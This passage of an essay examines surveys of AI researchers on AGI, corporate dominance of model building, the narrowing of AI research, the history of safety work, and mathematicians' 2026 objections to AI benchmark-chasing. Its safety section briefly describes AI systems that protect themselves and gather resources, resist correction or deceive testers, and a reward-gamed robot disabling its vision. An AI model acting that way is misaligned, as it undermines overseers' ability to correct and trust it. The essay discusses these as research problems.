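| What should come first? | 77% chose AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI |
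| Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Should researchers halt work aimed at AGI until they can fully control such systems? | 70% said no |
| If private companies develop AGI, should the public own it? | 82% said yes |

The 77% figure is weaker evidence of opposition to AGI than it looks, because the two options don't exclude each other. Someone who wants AGI if its benefits justify its risks could reasonably have chosen either. Most aircraft engineers would probably put acceptable safety before higher speed, but that wouldn't mean they opposed faster aeroplanes. If the same people answered the questions about priorities and about a halt, at least 47% (77 + 70 − 100) put the balance of risk and benefit first and also opposed a halt.

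A forced choice also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A researcher who would spend 45% of the field's money on AGI and one who would spend nothing on it may pick the same answer. Asking respondents to divide 100 points among several goals would have distinguished them. Opposition to a halt is also ambiguous. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that some respondents thought a halt would be unenforceable.

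Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 36% of them, or about 171 people, answered the questions for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar number answered the questions about AGI, chance alone could move the 77% by about six points either way. Self-selection could move it further, because people with strong views on AGI are more likely to answer questions about it. But an evenly divided community would produce a 77 to 23 split only if those who put the balance of risk and benefit first were more than three times as likely to answer as those who put AGI first. If they were one and a half times as likely, the true figure would be about 69%. So the majority is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

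The 76% figure is a forecast, and it has become outdated faster than the preferences. When AAAI ran the survey, developers had only recently begun training models to reason at length before answering. If that training counts as scaling up current approaches, many respondents probably underestimated how far those approaches would go. If it counts as a new approach, they may have been right that the old ones were not enough. Either way, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, AI experts know a great deal about AI but have no track record of predicting AGI.

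### How the question changes the answer

In 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They called it a metasurvey because respondents also had to guess their colleagues' answers. Respondents were divided on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that AGI was an important concern for them, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it.

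Only 17% agreed that existing methods, scaled up with the data and computing power that might exist this century, could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, almost three times the actual share, because people who believed in scaling were so prominent. On language tasks, that minority has since turned out to be closer to the truth than most of its colleagues.

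In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, which they reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable replies, mostly from universities and research organisations. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different machines in mind.

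Researchers can think AGI is inevitable without wanting it. According to Tech Brew (2025), 29% of respondents thought people should develop AI as quickly as possible, and about 40% disagreed. Most also thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. When asked how governments should change their AI funding, respondents favored healthcare and education most and military uses much less. This fits a preference for specific goals, although someone who expects AGI to cure diseases might see AGI research as healthcare research.

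O'Donovan and colleagues also emphasise that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. They take this as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The result is weak evidence for that, because each person could name only one worry and even the most common answer, malicious use, got just 11%. A further 4% named alignment and control, and half of the same people thought AGI inevitable.

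A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, gave almost the opposite impression. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, objects that such a question already promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and declined after reading the questions. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstated how worried the field is.

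The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. Wording made an even bigger difference within the AI Impacts survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the surveyors asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. A survey that asks about AGI with only one wording therefore deserves little confidence.

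### Who decides what gets built

Universities publish most AI research, but companies build almost all of the notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities made one without an industrial partner. Epoch AI chooses the notable models for reasons such as technical advances, historical significance and citations, so the list does not include every model. Universities wrote 68% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations are known, and companies wrote 11.5%.

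Money explains much of this difference. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that non-defence US government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. They also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report* puts corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, including $344.7 billion of private investment, about half of it in generative AI.

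An academic majority that prefers other goals therefore has little direct control over the largest experiments. These researchers can choose their own subjects, but they often have to use models that companies trained to serve company goals. They may also know little about how those models were trained, because developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

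### Has AI research narrowed?

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tried to measure the variety of AI research in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They sorted papers from a large preprint collection by topic and applied several measures of diversity, including one called Rao-Stirling:

D = Σ p(i) × p(j) × d(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of research on topics i and j, d(i, j) is how different those topics are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every pair of topics. Suppose a field has only two topics, which are completely different. If each gets half the papers, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one gets 90%, D falls to 0.09. D also falls if the shares stay equal but the topics become more alike, as they might if researchers in both started using the same method.

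They found that the variety of research topics grew when deep learning first spread, then stagnated or perhaps declined. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities and concentrated on those useful to digital businesses, such as language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that worked closely with companies also had a comparatively narrow range, and smaller institutions may have helped sustain research on other topics.

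Other researchers have found that people in machine learning rely on data from a few institutions and give a narrow range of reasons for their work. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues showed that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they examined. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and found that 15% explained how the work met a need in society and 1% discussed possible harm.

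These studies mostly cover research from before ChatGPT. Of the 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted in 2024, about 34,000 covered generative AI and 118,000 covered computer vision. University researchers had clearly not all switched to language models. But a count of papers gives a student's project the same weight as a $100 million training run, so the literature can look varied while most of the field's resources go to one kind of system.

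### The goal, the money and the method

A shared goal could narrow research, but so could the hope of profit or the success of one method. The success of deep learning had a large effect on research before AGI was a respectable goal. In 2012 a neural network won the main contest for recognising objects in photographs with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The lower error rate gave computer-vision researchers a reason to switch to neural networks whether or not they wanted AGI, and most did so within a few years.

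Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in 2020 that an idea's success also depends partly on whether it suits the available hardware. Neural networks, for example, happened to suit the graphics chips developed for video games. A method that needed a different kind of chip might have been just as promising, but its supporters would have struggled to show it.

In 2024 Bernard Koch and David Peterson traced the uniformity to American government funders, who from the 1980s increasingly judged AI projects by their scores on shared benchmarks. If Koch and Peterson are right, a demand for measurable results helped narrow the field long before companies were racing to build AGI, which is awkward for supporters of near-term practical methods.

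Comparing companies helps to separate the goal from the other causes.

| Company | Did its leaders aim at human-level AI or beyond? | Did it sell AI products early on? | What it worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, from 2020 | Large language models |
| Mistral AI | No, according to its chief executive in 2024 | Yes | Large language models |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Large language models for businesses |
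| Ndea, founded in 2025 by François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Yes | No | Programs that write programs, guided by deep learning |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence, Yann LeCun's company | Yes, though LeCun dislikes the term "AGI" | No | World models |

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it. His company still built much the same kind of model as OpenAI. The people who wanted human-level AI but had no products to sell were freer to try something else. In this small group, having customers predicts a company's method better than its ultimate goal does.

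Five companies are too few to settle the matter, especially since people who dislike language models have a reason to found a company that avoids them. OpenAI's example also supports the opposite view, because it spent millions of dollars on GPT-3 before there was an obvious market. The goal may have helped start work on large language models, and profit has since kept many companies working on them. Stanford HAI reports that leading AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, along with their spending on computing.

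### Did language models delay AGI?

Chollet made a more specific complaint on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed it for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting a wave of enthusiasm in which language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He considered them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Chollet wants general intelligence himself, but thinks that others pursuing it chose the wrong method. He also had an interest in the matter, since he and Knoop had just launched a prize for new approaches.

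Publication has become less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Developers released the training code for about half of notable models in 2020, but withheld it for nearly all of them by 2025. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024. Commercial rivalry explains most of this decline in openness, and a company that sold language models would have similar reasons for secrecy even if it didn't want AGI.

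There is less support for the claim that language models crowded out other research. In May 2024, LeCun was worried enough to advise students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, because large companies were already handling them. But his advice also shows that other work was still possible. A student could pursue world models without a large company's budget, though perhaps with worse job prospects.

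Later results count against the estimate of five to ten years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored 75.7% on Chollet's own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and he called the result a genuine breakthrough. Developers have since added to language models, rather than abandoning them, and in doing so have overcome the weakness that his puzzles exposed.

OpenAI set the field back five years only if some neglected method was on course to produce AGI five years sooner than whatever eventually does, and nobody has identified such a method. A weaker version of the complaint is more plausible. Today's models still don't keep learning from experience after training, and researchers might have made more progress on that problem if more of them had worked on it.

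### Who worked on safety

Most AI researchers avoided talking about general intelligence between the 1990s and the mid-2010s, so people outside the mainstream did much of the early work on controlling it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. At the first full AGI conference, in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. People now call this tendency instrumental convergence.

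Mainstream researchers did pay some attention to safety. AAAI's 2008–09 panel called for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph, a finding that started a large body of work on reliability. They were studying ordinary image classifiers, and their work did not depend on any view about AGI.

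Research on systems that might resist correction or deceive the people testing them was mostly missing. That began to change in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, with money from Elon Musk, gave about $7 million to 37 research projects. The following year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase in its way if it were rewarded for moving a box quickly, or disable its vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. Researchers could work on these problems without joining an argument about superintelligence.

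In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 such choices. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions. So two laboratories that openly aimed at AGI produced a safety method that proved very practical.

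It is hard to say how much harm the earlier silence did. There were no capable general systems to study in 2005, and theorists who imagined a single machine with one fixed goal did not anticipate language models well. A larger and more varied group might have considered more kinds of machine. The greater harm was probably that few experienced people were available when capable general systems did arrive. A doctorate takes about five years, so a professor who took up the subject in 2009 could have trained two generations of students by 2019.

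Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of the 111 AI experts in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022, even counting work on the reliability of present-day systems.

It is easier to ask a company what precautions it takes if it openly says it is trying to build AGI than if it denies it. In 2023 GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI, asked experts about 50 possible safety practices. Some of the experts worked at companies trying to build AGI. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that such companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it.

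But openness does not guarantee resources for safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up within a year. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's goal had given it a reason to create the team, but the team had to compete with products for resources.

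### Famous problems as benchmarks

The choice of goal now affects fields outside AI. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many branches of mathematics, but wrote that companies' use of those problems as a benchmark is "detrimental to the science of mathematics". More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16.

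The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign that mathematicians understood something better, because the problem had resisted everyone until somebody had a new idea. Others then spent years giving talks about the idea, simplifying it and connecting it to older work, until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If a company aims to solve as many famous problems as it can, it has no reason to wait for this later work, and its solutions no longer indicate better understanding.

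They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write up methods properly or credit earlier work. The three OpenAI manuscripts withdrawn in October over a sign error give some support to the complaint about haste, as does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can yet read as an ordinary argument.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He got nowhere, but found a pattern in the differences between powers. For cubes it looks like this:

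- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- Differences of those: 6, 6

The last row is always 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. For fourth powers, one more round of subtraction always gives 24, or 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. When Gowers later met the subject in class, he understood it much better because he had discovered this himself. He would have missed that if a machine had told him the answer.

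Gowers objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians work on problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he does not want to tell problem-solvers, including himself, that their temperament is wrong.

Gowers's own research is a clear example of how one method's success can change what people study. His group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove interesting theorems so that computers could do the same. Language models can now find such proofs without those insights, which removes one of the group's main motivations. Gowers still thinks the work is worth doing for what it reveals about human reasoning, but a funder who cares only about theorems might not agree.

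In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a sharper criticism. He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages. He adds that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. That comparison is weak, though, because unlike a sailor who wants to know where the ship is, many mathematicians want the explanation more than the answer.

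M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, thinks the medallists blame companies for a problem that universities created. Departments count papers, and young mathematicians have long known they must publish or perish. Doğan writes that it would be odd to spend decades rewarding output and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". This is the most useful of the criticisms, because mathematicians can change how they hire and award prizes without a company's permission. For instance, they could give more credit for explaining a machine's proof and less for being the first to announce a result.

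Other sciences suggest that pursuing a benchmark does the most harm when the field does not need the answers it produces. Biologists can use a protein's shape to design an experiment or a drug even if AlphaFold has not explained why the protein folds that way, so success in the structure-prediction contest helped them directly. DeepMind's work on materials was received less warmly. In November 2023 the company announced 2.2 million predicted crystals, 380,000 of which it considered the most stable. Chemists already had plenty of hypothetical crystals, and when Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions the following year, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

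AI may also be narrowing other sciences. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million research papers in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics they studied was about 5% smaller. AI works best where data is plentiful, which may draw scientists towards subjects that are already well studied. The narrowing is small, and scientists who choose to use AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

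The pursuit of AGI probably influences mathematics more directly than it influences most AI research, because few customers will pay for a proof about fluids. A company that solves a famous problem gives a striking demonstration of its model's general reasoning and impresses investors. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, long an optimist about AI in mathematics, appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before signing the declaration. Tao now complains that companies are racing to build powerful autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society".
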